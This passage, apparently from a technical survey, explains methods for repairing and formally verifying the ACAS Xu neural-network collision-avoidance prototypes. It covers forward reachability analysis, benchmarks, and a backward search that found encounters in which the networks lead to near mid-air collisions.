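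The loop of searching and retraining can run forever, as the same paper shows with a simple example. A network computes θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and its output must never be negative, so θ has to be at least 1. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2. If each repair makes θ just large enough to remove the latest counterexample, θ never exceeds 1/2. If the verifier instead returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, the loop would end after one repair.

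In practice, repair succeeded on all 34 networks when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, but on only 82.5% when it always searched for the worst one, because it ran out of time on the others.

One repair of N₂,₇ had agreement far below the median. It satisfied property 2 but agreed with the original network in only 14.5% of states, although the scores had changed by an average of just 0.16. Another repair of the same network, using different counterexamples, changed the scores by 0.17 on average and kept 99.5% agreement. The most likely explanation is that two advisories are almost tied across most of this network's input range, so a tiny shift in the scores can reverse their order nearly everywhere.

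Even at 99.6% agreement, every changed advisory is unnecessary damage, because a perfect repair of property 2 could swap COC with the second-worst advisory and leave the best one alone. The advisory typically changed in 0.4% of states, which is about 20 times the share of the input range that property 2 covers. Katz and colleagues considered the original violations acceptable, so such a repair could easily do more harm than good.

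### The smallest change to the weights

Verification searches through a network's inputs while keeping its weights fixed. In 2020, Goldberger and colleagues instead fixed a few inputs and searched for the smallest change to the weights that would correct the outputs for those inputs, a method called minimal modification. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the method could repair only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days.

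A small change to the weights can also make a network much less accurate on other inputs. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) examined an image network repaired by minimal modification. The repair corrected 25 images but reduced the network's accuracy on other images from 96.8% to 6.7%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a much faster way to repair a single layer. A simplified version of their own example shows how it works. The network has one input and two ReLU nodes:

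y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

The property requires y to be between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network violates it, because y falls to −1 at x = 1 and stays there.

Changing a weight in this network can both change a node's slope and move its kink. If the second node becomes ReLU(2x − 1), its slope doubles and its kink moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5. As a result, the output at a fixed input does not change linearly with the weight. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which nodes are active, and the other, whose weights can change, computes the values. The kinks then stay in place, and the output at any given input depends linearly on the weights of the layer being repaired.

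Between kinks, the output is a straight line, which stays within the limits if both its ends do. Checking every x from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore comes down to checking the ends of two line segments, one from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 1 to 1.5. Let *a* be the change in the first node's weight, *b* the change in the second node's weight and *c* the change in its constant. The following four values must all lie between −0.8 and −0.4:

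- At x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a
- At x = 1, on the left segment: −1 − a
- At x = 1, on the right segment: −1 − a + b + c
- At x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first value is at most −0.4 only if *a* is at least −0.2, and the second is at least −0.8 only if *a* is at most −0.2. So *a* must be −0.2. The other two values are then within the limits, so *b* and *c* can be zero. The repair reduces the first node's weight from 1 to 0.8.

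| x | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 |

The largest output change in the table is at x = 2, outside the region that needed repair. The repair makes the smallest possible change to the weights, but this doesn't keep output changes small outside that region.

For a real network, a linear programming solver finds the smallest change. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to property 8 on N₂,₉, with two compromises. The property's region has five dimensions, but they could compute the network's linear pieces only on two-dimensional slices, so they chose ten random slices that contained violations. Property 8 also allows two advisories, COC and weak left, but a linear program cannot express "or", so at each point they required whichever of the two the original network had ranked higher.

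The repair took 21.2 seconds and changed only the last layer. It provably removed every violation on the ten slices, and all 5,466 test points that had been correct stayed correct. Ordinary retraining on sampled points made 650 of them incorrect.

But the repaired network still violates property 8. The repair corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 known violations outside the ten slices, leaving 290. The proof covers only the slices, which have zero volume in the five-dimensional region.

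### Patching one linear piece

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for each faulty linear piece. Suppose the tiny network above outputs −1 for every x from 1 to 2 but must output at least −0.8 there. The patch adds 0.2 over that whole piece and fades to zero just outside it. A setting controls how quickly it fades. At a value of 10, the patch has no effect at x = 0.9 or below, so the output at x = 0.5 stays at −0.5. The patched network also remains continuous, whereas the two-copy method can make the output jump where two pieces meet.

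The collision avoidance experiment with REASSURE used a HorizontalCAS network, which has only three inputs. The property was similar to property 5 and required a "strong right" advisory when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The network violated it on 87 linear pieces. REASSURE repaired all of them in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy on the training data fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also repaired all 87, but it took 26 seconds and reduced accuracy to 85.6%.

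Patches take up memory, though. Each added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700 to a network that started with around 3,000. This is a serious drawback for networks meant to compress a table, especially since a region of an ACAS Xu network can contain thousands of pieces. Patching may also reduce performance inside the repaired pieces. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE made controllers perform significantly worse there.

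### Enforcing the property during training or in flight

ART, a method from 2020, makes proving the property part of training. For a box of inputs, it computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs and adds a penalty if those limits allow a violation. For instance, if an output must not exceed 2 but the computed limit is 2.6, training has to lower the limit by 0.6. Once the penalty reaches zero, the property holds for every input in the box, but the method cannot guarantee that training will reach that point.

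Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) report in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that ART succeeded on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. However, agreement with the original networks fell to 94.4% on the 36 they counted as unsafe and to 94.3% on the other nine, which had needed no repair.

Leino and colleagues leave the network unchanged and add a layer that corrects its output in flight. The layer checks which properties apply to the current input. If the scores break one of them, it searches for an order of the advisories that satisfies them all and rearranges the scores to match, keeping the network's original advisory whenever the properties allow it. Correcting a violation of property 2 moves COC out of last place without changing the advisory, while correcting a violation of property 8 requires a different advisory. The layer can enforce nine of the ten properties but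 not property 1, which limits the size of a score rather than its rank.

All 45 corrected networks satisfied their properties and agreed with the originals at every test point. The agreement was partly luck, because the test points included no violations that required a different advisory. The correction added 0.26 milliseconds per evaluation on a desktop graphics processor, making each evaluation up to eight times slower. That could be too slow for older avionics.

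The layer enforces only properties that someone has written down. The safety net that Christensen and colleagues study instead overrides the network with entries from the table.

### Checking a repaired network

None of these ACAS Xu experiments compared the repaired networks with the original score table, which isn't public. Leino and colleagues tested each network on 5,000 random points and counted the original network's advisories as correct. Repeating the original's mistakes therefore raises a network's score, and the overall score may again be high even if advisories have changed in states where the ownship has to turn.

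Fu and Li came closer to a real check, because the training data for HorizontalCAS come from its score table. Repairing 10, 20 or 50 pieces raised accuracy slightly, from 97.9% to 98.1%, but repairing all 87 lowered it to 97.8%. Some of the last 37 pieces may have matched the table before the repair. If so, the property was wrong there, and enforcing it moved the network further from the table.

The experiments also did not test whether the repaired networks keep aircraft apart in simulated encounters. Simulations could reveal problems that do not show up in agreement figures, such as advisories that change direction too often during an encounter.

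Recent work on other controllers does test repairs this way. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) compares the safety of a docking controller before and after repair in 1,000 simulated runs. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adds new obstacles to simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and tests whether a local repair makes the whole system safe again.

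## Following a whole encounter forward in time

The ten properties are all open-loop, so a proof of any one covers only a second of flight. If N₁,₁ outputs strong right, as property 5 requires, the next advisory comes a second later from N₅,₁, to which property 5 does not apply. Proving all ten properties would therefore not show that the aircraft stay apart.

An encounter can go wrong even if every advisory in it is sensible. Suppose an intruder flies level, and a simple system tells the ownship to climb when it is above the intruder and to descend when it is below. The ownship's pilot follows every advisory one second late, climbing or descending at 25 feet per second. The last advisory before the table starts was to climb.

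| Second | Ownship's position | Advisory | Pilot's action until the next second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 ft below intruder | Descend | Climbs |
| 1 | 15 ft above intruder | Climb | Descends |
| 2 | 10 ft below intruder | Descend | Climbs |
| 3 | 15 ft above intruder | Climb | Descends |

Every advisory points away from the intruder, so checking any single second would reveal nothing wrong. But the ownship never gets more than 15 feet from the intruder's altitude. In vertical analyses, an NMAC is a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so the two aircraft will have one as soon as they come within 500 feet horizontally. Real aircraft can't reverse their vertical speed instantly, but Julian and Kochenderfer found the same pattern in trained networks.

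### Dividing the encounter into cells

Julian and Kochenderfer tested their method on VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. VerticalCAS gives nine climb and descend advisories and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Its τ counts down to the loss of horizontal separation. HorizontalCAS gives the same five advisories as ACAS Xu. The networks of both systems have three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 nodes, so they are much smaller than the prototype networks. In the 2019 experiments, the HorizontalCAS ownship flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

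To prove that a system avoids NMACs, Julian and Kochenderfer divide the state space into small boxes called cells and work out which cells an encounter can reach:

1. They start with every cell in which an encounter can begin, meaning those with the largest τ or with the intruder at the edge of the sensing range.
2. For each reachable cell, the verifier ReluVal finds every advisory that the network might give somewhere in the cell.
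3. For each of these advisories, they compute a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Every cell that this region touches counts as reachable in the next second.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until an NMAC cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC cell, the system is safe for all time, because another second would add nothing new.

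The method overapproximates, so its reachable set contains every state that can occur and some that cannot. A proof of safety is therefore valid for the modelled aircraft, but an NMAC cell in the reachable set may be a false alarm.

For VerticalCAS with a level intruder, the calculation in step 3 is short. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration, then one second later

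h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

If a cell covers h from 100 to 110 feet and v from 0 to 2 feet per second, and the advisory is to descend, with a = −12.2, then h′ is between 104.1 and 116.1 feet and v′ is between −12.2 and −10.2. If all cells are 10 feet tall and 2 feet per second wide, this region overlaps four of them. The next step has to treat all four as fully reachable, although the states the aircraft can actually reach fill only part of them.

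Julian and Kochenderfer cut off some impossible corners of the region using the fact that 2h′ + v′ always equals 2h − v. In this example, that value must lie between 198 and 220, which excludes the corner where h′ = 116.1 and v′ = −10.2. Smaller cells also help, so they used the smallest ones where the aircraft are close together.

| System | Cells | ReluVal queries | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
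| VerticalCAS | 653,600 | 52.5 million | 5.54 CPU-hours |
| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 14.8 billion | 227 CPU-hours |

On average a query took well under a millisecond, because the cells are tiny and the networks are small.

### What it took to prove the two systems safe

Dynamic programming weights unlikely pilot behaviour by its probability, but a proof must cover everything the model allows. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore started with a pilot who responds with exactly the average acceleration for each advisory, then widened the range by δ in both directions. After COC, the ownship could accelerate at up to 3 + δ feet per second squared either way.

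| δ (ft/s²) | Least vertical separation at τ = 0 | Least separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | – | No |

At δ = 5, the proof covers a wider range of responses to climb and descend advisories than the score table does. But it covers a narrower range of ownship accelerations after COC, and it covers only intruders that stay level throughout, while the table also covers intruders that accelerate. The analysis continues past τ = 0 because the intruder might be flying alongside the ownship, in which case they have to stay vertically separated indefinitely. For δ = 0, the set stopped changing after another 29 seconds.

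The proof no longer held when the pilot could follow any advisory from the last three seconds. Many NMAC cells became reachable even at δ = 0, because the networks kept reversing between climb and descend. Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost that keeps the previous advisory whenever the system would otherwise reverse a second time. This rule made the system provably safe again, so the proof covers the networks only in combination with the rule.

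HorizontalCAS was harder because its original inputs, distance and angle, gave very loose bounds on where a cell could go, so new networks had to be trained on x and y coordinates. With δ = 0, meaning exact turns and an intruder that flies straight, the new networks provably kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof assumes strong turns of 3.5 degrees per second, slightly faster than the 3 degrees per second of ACAS Xu.

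Even a slight increase in δ made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the penalty for alerts in the table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often and were provably safe up to δ = 0.2 degrees per second. An intruder within that limit is still very predictable, since the table allows it to turn at up to 1 degree per second.

Two other attempts failed. In the first, both aircraft flew at the same speed, and errors from the overapproximation let the intruder move gradually closer until it reached an NMAC cell. The method can't prove safety against an intruder at least as fast and agile as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase it. The second attempt allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance. ReluVal took about 100 times as long, and many of the enlarged cells permitted both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory was,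 so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily but do not report a proof with that change.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that the method checks the aircraft's positions only once per second, so it could miss an NMAC between checks. The HorizontalCAS proof with δ = 0 has a large enough margin to rule this out. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are 1,046 feet apart at two consecutive checks, they can't have come closer than about 850 feet in between. The VerticalCAS result for δ = 5 has a margin of only one foot, which is too small to rule out a missed NMAC.

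### How boxes grow and branches multiply

Clavière and colleagues analysed five of the 45 prototype networks, those for τ = 0. Their encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet of the ownship. The ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies straight at 600. They divided the intruder's possible positions into 629 arcs and its headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes, and followed each box for up to 20 seconds. Unlike Julian and Kochenderfer, they bounded the aircraft's positions at every moment, not just once per second.

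A box consists of one range for each variable, so it is easy to calculate with but often fits badly. In coordinates attached to the ownship, a strong turn rotates the intruder's position by three degrees every second. To contain a square rotated by three degrees, an upright square must be cos 3° + sin 3° = 1.051 times as wide. If the analysis draws a new upright square around the rotated one every second, the square will be 2.7 times as wide after 20 seconds of turning, even if nothing else makes it grow.

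Advisories add a second kind of growth. When a box extends across the border between weak left and COC, the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and each leads to a different network. With five advisories, each box can become five every second, so in the worst case there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, boxes after 20 seconds.

Clavière and colleagues avoided this by keeping at most five boxes at a time. Whenever there were more, they merged the two closest boxes with the same advisory into the smallest box containing both. Merging saves time but makes the result less precise, because the merged box also includes the gap between the two, where the intruder may never be. The merged box is also more likely to cross another border, which causes further branching.

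When the analysis could not prove a starting box safe, Clavière and colleagues split it into eight smaller boxes and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. That share was about 75% when the intruder approached from the front left or front right, and 85–100% when it approached from other directions.

The remaining 9.7% include some encounters in which no network could prevent an NMAC. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft would meet after little more than six seconds. The model applies each advisory one second after the network receives the state, so the ownship flies straight for the first second. Even if it then makes a strong turn for the rest of the encounter, it passes within about 490 feet of the intruder, which is an NMAC. Starting the aircraft 8,000 feet apart keeps the analysis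 short but includes these unavoidable cases.

### Star sets

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, extended work they had first presented in 2021. They analysed the same five networks with star sets, which can fit a tilted region much more closely than boxes. A star set contains all points of the form

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

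where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions and the α's can take any values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Rotating the set only requires rotating c and the v's, so a tilted set stays tilted and does not grow. The weighted sums in a network's layers work the same way. At a ReLU node that could be in either phase, the analysis can cut the set in two, which is exact but produces more sets, or use a slightly larger set that covers both halves.

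Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also reduced the branching by recording which advisory belongs to which set of positions. In their example, every set allows two advisories at every step, so the number of sets doubles each time and reaches 512 at the tenth step. Without that record, the program has to combine all the sets with all five advisories. The number of sets then grows fivefold at each step from the third on and reaches 781,250 at the tenth.

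In ten closed-loop test cases, the aircraft start at the same altitude and on a collision course. The ownship's starting position can vary by up to 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. The starting speeds and headings are exact, and the intruder flies straight. Two programs, nnenum and NNV, proved all ten cases safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV took about 39 hours. Part of the difference comes from how they model the aircraft's motion. NNV encloses the solutions of the nonlinear equations, while nnenum builds a local linear approximation from simulations. The approximation is faster but gives a weaker guarantee unless its error is also bounded.

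The two programs sometimes predicted different flight paths. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations with each program's model for the case where the intruder chases the ownship from behind. The ownship's sideways positions differed by 243 feet on average and by up to 1,100 feet. Both models kept the aircraft apart, but small numerical differences evidently changed some of the advisories.

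Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present their results as an improvement on the 75% that Clavière and colleagues achieved for intruders approaching from the side. Star sets are more precise, but the encounters were also much easier. In the head-on case, for example, the aircraft start 120,000 feet apart, about twice the largest distance in the networks' input range, and have 100 seconds before they would meet. The networks also give a new advisory every two seconds in these tests, instead of once a second.

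The ten cases cover only a small part of the possible encounters, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* reports encounters, found by searching backward from collisions, in which the prototype networks fail even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

### The closed-loop benchmark proposal

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty, T1 to T8. Each encounter starts with the aircraft between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart, so the networks can issue advisories throughout the approach. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position, while T8 also varies its heading and both aircraft's speeds over their full ranges.

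The paper reports a million random simulations of each benchmark with τ = 0 and counts a separation under 500 feet as a collision. It labels the results both as percentages and as collisions per million. Only percentages make sense, because the value for T8 is 0.0008, and a million simulations can't produce a fraction of a collision. The table gives the results in collisions per million, converted from percentages. In the last column, the intruder makes the same turn throughout the encounter, and the figure is for the most dangerous of the four turns.

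| Benchmark | What varies | Straight intruder | Turning intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder's position | 2,333 | 10,607 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 | 9,920 |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 2,258 | 21,898 |
| T4 | Position and heading | 687 | 4,414 |
| T5 | Position and intruder's speed | 258 | 2,597 |
| T6 | Heading and both speeds | 22 | 1,680 |
| T7 | Position and both speeds | 4 | 940 |
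| T8 | All of these | 8 | 599 |

The lower rates for T6 to T8 are not evidence that the networks do better there, because the tests cover different encounters. In T1, for example, the ownship always flies at about 111 feet per second and the intruder at about 1,019, so the ownship has little chance to get out of the way. T8 samples encounters across all speeds and headings, and in most of them the aircraft never come close to each other.

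Sheikhi and Bak's simulations found eight collisions in T8, so no tool can prove it safe as stated. The same is true of the other seven benchmarks. A verifier can still prove parts of the benchmarks safe or find collisions that random simulation misses, but Sheikhi and Bak believed that fully verifying T8 was beyond existing tools. They also suggested harder versions with position errors of 100 feet, advisories delayed by up to a quarter of a second, imprecise turns, and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter with 16 variables per aircraft.

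The annual ARCH-COMP competition, the closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP, has not adopted the proposal. Its 2026 edition used the same 12 benchmarks for neural network controllers as the year before, and the only collision avoidance system among them is VerticalCAS (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

In that benchmark, the ownship is about 130 feet above the intruder and descending towards it. It has to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds. The verifier CORA produced the following results for two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle of the accelerations an advisory allows and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

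| Initial descent rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

Each result took less than a quarter of a second to compute. CORA doesn't normally support systems that switch between several networks, so its developers wrote a special algorithm for this benchmark. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same outcomes for the previous year.

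A violation here is not an NMAC, because the benchmark starts at τ = 25 and ends ten seconds later, when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The requirement is also impossible to meet at the two highest descent rates. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be less than 100 feet above it after two seconds, even if it immediately begins the strongest climb that any advisory allows. At 28.5 feet per second, this happens from every starting altitude in the benchmark.

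## Searching backward from a collision

Forward analysis has to follow every possible encounter, although very few bring the aircraft close together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu is Unsafe*, started from collisions and worked backward in one-second steps to find the earlier states that could have led to them. They were trying to prove that the 45 prototype networks keep aircraft apart at all speeds and from all directions, but within a minute their program found an encounter in which the networks fail.

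Bak and Tran made the conditions as easy for the networks as they could:

- The sensors are exact.
- The ownship follows every advisory at once and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.
- A near mid-air collision (NMAC) counts only if it shows up at one of the checks made once a second.

Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range. Either τ is zero throughout, because the aircraft are at the same altitude, or it counts down by one every second.

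Real intruders turn and real sensors are noisy, so a proof under these conditions would not show that a real aircraft is safe. A failure is more informative because it must come from the networks. The intruder does not turn, the sensors have no noise, and even at the highest possible closing speed the ownship has 25 seconds to get out of the way. Julian and colleagues' simulations had produced an NMAC in about one encounter in 7,000, but they included noise and manoeuvring intruders, so the rate alone doesn't show whether the networks were at fault.

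### Rounding the state

To run an encounter in reverse, the program has to find every state in which a network would have given a particular advisory. That is normally as hard as any other verification problem. Bak and Tran avoided it by rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. If the grid has 500-foot squares, an intruder anywhere between 1,000 and 1,500 feet east of the ownship is treated as 1,250 feet east. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and the program can run it on each one, regardless of the number and type of its layers.

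Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had already used rounding to check open-loop properties. They argued that rounding loses little accuracy, because a system that reads a lookup table also uses the nearest grid point. The developers of the released networks told them that regulations prevented sharing the training data, so they trained two networks on an extended HorizontalCAS table with 860,672 states. Only 60 of those states lie in the region of property 9. Running the larger network on all 60 took 0.002 seconds, while the verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check the same property on the unrounded network. Running it on the whole table took 0.87 seconds, and the resulting outputs are enough to check any number of such properties.

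Jia and Rinard rounded the network's inputs, such as distance and angle, while Bak and Tran rounded the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft. A cell defined by distance and angle has curved sides, but a grid square in x and y has straight ones, so the program can cut a set of states exactly along the grid lines.

### One second back

A turn looks nonlinear when written with a heading angle, but it becomes linear when the velocity is split into two components. If the ownship turns at a constant rate c, in radians per second, then

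dx/dt = v_x

dy/dt = v_y

dv_x/dt = −c · v_y

dv_y/dt = c · v_x

With four variables for each aircraft, the state is a list s of eight numbers, and ds/dt = A · s, where the matrix A depends only on the advisory. One second of flight multiplies s by e^A, so multiplying by e^(−A) recovers the state one second earlier. The program applies this backward step to polytopes, which are convex regions with flat sides. It stores them essentially as the star sets described earlier, so the step adds no error.

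Only the aircraft's relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran assumed that at the moment of collision the intruder is at the origin and flying due east. They covered every possible position, heading and speed of the ownship with polytopes, along with every speed of the intruder. For each polytope and each possible last advisory, the search works as follows:

1. Move the whole set back one second, undoing the last advisory.
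2. List the grid cells that the earlier set touches.
3. Run the network on each of these cells and keep the cells where it gives the advisory just undone. Repeat this for each of the five advisories that could have come before, since each one selects a different network.
4. If a cell that remains lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report an unsafe encounter.
5. Otherwise go back another second from the cells that remain. If there are none, this collision cannot happen.

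Suppose the aircraft are 250 feet apart after a strong right turn, and undoing that turn puts them 1,300 feet apart. The turn was possible only if at least one of the five networks outputs strong right in the earlier state. If none does, the branch ends. If only the network for a previous advisory of weak right does, the search continues from that state by undoing a weak right turn.

Searching backward also saves computation. With 500-foot squares, each network's range contains about 1.5 billion rounded states, but the search evaluates only those from which a collision might follow.

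### From a rounded collision to a real one

An unsafe encounter in the rounded system may be safe in the original one, where the network receives the exact state. The program therefore picks a starting point near the middle of the unsafe starting set and simulates the encounter forward without rounding. If the aircraft stay apart, the program halves one of the three grid sizes (position, speed or heading) and searches again.

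Bak and Tran proved that the method is sound. Any unsafe encounter of the rounded system ends in one of the polytopes, and the backward search keeps every earlier state of that encounter, so the search cannot miss the start. In theory a search could continue forever without reaching a valid start, but they never saw this happen.

The completeness claim is that refining the grid eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original system. If every starting state in a small ball leads to a collision through the same advisories, the end states fill a region with nonzero volume. A fine enough grid then produces a polytope inside that region, and any starting point obtained from that polytope leads to a real collision. If the collisions are isolated points, the argument relies on computers storing numbers with finitely many digits and has little practical value.

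This is weaker than completeness for Reluplex, because the two possible outcomes concern different systems. A proof that the rounded system is safe does not show that the original is safe. The proof would apply to a real aircraft only if the designers built the same rounding into the aircraft's software.

### The collisions

Bak and Tran began with 500-foot squares, speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees. The NMAC circle needs four squares, the ownship's speed 11 steps, the intruder's speed 12 and the heading 240. With five last advisories and the two cases for τ, this gives

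4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

starting sets for the search. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the first unsafe encounters usually appeared in less than a minute. They were also collisions in the original system, so these cases needed no refinement.

The table lists the four encounters that Bak and Tran describe in detail. The third comes from a later search with a finer grid. The last column can be calculated from the starting positions and velocities.

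| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final separation | Closest approach if neither turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder crosses from the front left | 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | 493 ft |
| Intruder overtakes from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | 4,260 ft |
| Fast ownship, τ counting down from 75 | 964 | 1,198 | 498.5 ft | 4,740 ft, with τ still at 36 |
| Slower intruder crosses from the front right | 111 | 390 | 471 ft | 75 ft |

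The second encounter is the most troubling, because the aircraft would not have had an NMAC without the system. Some of the advisories from that encounter follow, with the angles rounded.

| Second | Distance (ft) | Angle to intruder | Intruder's heading relative to ownship | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,462 | 165° left | 17° right | COC |
| 8 | 54,540 | 166° left | 17° right | Weak right |
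| 17 | 45,667 | 180° | 4° right | Weak right |
| 30 | 32,849 | 160° right | 16° left | Weak right |
| 45 | 17,846 | 136° right | 38° left | Weak right |
| 55 | 7,604 | 120° right | 53° left | Strong right |
| 59 | 3,418 | 107° right | 65° left | Weak right |
| 61 | 1,299 | 101° right | 68° left | Strong right |
| 62 | 254 | 77° right | 71° left | NMAC |

At second 8, the intruder is ten miles behind the ownship. Its track runs about 2,400 feet to the ownship's right, and the ownship is slowly moving away from that track. N₁,₁ nevertheless outputs a weak right turn, towards the track. By second 19 the two aircraft are flying almost parallel, and after that every further degree of turn brings the ownship closer to the intruder's track. The networks never stop the turn. They tighten it at second 55, relax it at second 59 and tighten it again at second 61. The ownship has turned 88 degrees by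 the time the intruder reaches it.

N₁,₁ is also the network proven to satisfy property 6, which requires COC when the intruder is far away, not ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the ownship. The proof doesn't cover this case, because here the intruder flies in nearly the same direction as the ownship.

In the first encounter, the system orders a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range. The ownship still has about 50 seconds after this advisory, and a strong left turn held for 24 of them would have kept it more than 4,400 feet from the intruder's track. Bak and Tran suggest that the ownship is too slow and that a longer range might help, but it was fast enough to avoid the intruder at the existing range if the networks had turned it left instead of right.

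The fourth encounter is the one with the long weak left turn described earlier. At second 142 the intruder, now almost directly behind, moves from the ownship's right to its left. It has moved by little more than one degree, but the network's input angle jumps from −179 to +179 degrees. In the same second the advisory changes from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. Nothing built into a network makes it treat the two ends of the angle range as the same direction. But the table may also switch from left to right when the intruder passes behind, so the network's switch isn't necessarily a copying error.

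### How rare the collisions are

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same ideal conditions. In 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, they found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. Where τ counted down, they found only about seven collisions in all 150 million encounters.

Random testing would therefore have exposed only part of the problem. In the level encounters that ended in a collision, the ownship flew at 133 feet per second on average and the intruder at 998. Across all 150 million encounters, the fastest ownship in a collision flew at 452 feet per second and the slowest intruder at 928. The backward search found level collisions with an ownship at 882 feet per second and with an intruder at 390.

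These rates come from drawing speeds and directions uniformly, so they do not predict how often such encounters would occur in real traffic. But they explain how the networks could do well in earlier tests. Designers usually judge a collision avoidance system by how many NMACs it prevents overall, and a system can score well on that measure while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

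### A proof for fast ownships

Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. They proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. The proof used 250-foot squares and speed steps of 50 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million starting sets and took 32 minutes.

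They also tested the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS. The search proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, while the forward analysis of HorizontalCAS had taken 227 CPU-hours on smaller networks. But the forward proof covers networks that receive the exact state, and its later versions allow imprecise turns.

Like the forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, the proof for fast ownships could miss an NMAC between checks. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole NMAC circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks, but it would have to start from slightly larger sets.

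When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, refinement led to the third collision in the table. This case is less convincing than the others. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when τ reaches zero, only 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit for an NMAC. The program also sometimes ran the wrong network, because Bak and Tran list the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds, while the released networks use 40. The error affects ten seconds of the listed encounter. At τ = 55, for example, the program runs N₃,₆, although N₃,₇, for τ = 60, is closer. With the right networks, the separation might have been a little larger.

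The same mistake affects the half of the safety proof in which τ counts down, but it does not affect the level collisions. Sheikhi and Bak later listed the values correctly. In their simulations that started with τ above 25, two of the eight benchmarks still produced collisions, at rates of three and five per million encounters.

### The networks, the table and the standard

The level collisions show that the released networks, running on their own, sometimes steer an aircraft into an NMAC under ideal conditions. Bak and Tran published their code, so anyone can replay the encounters.

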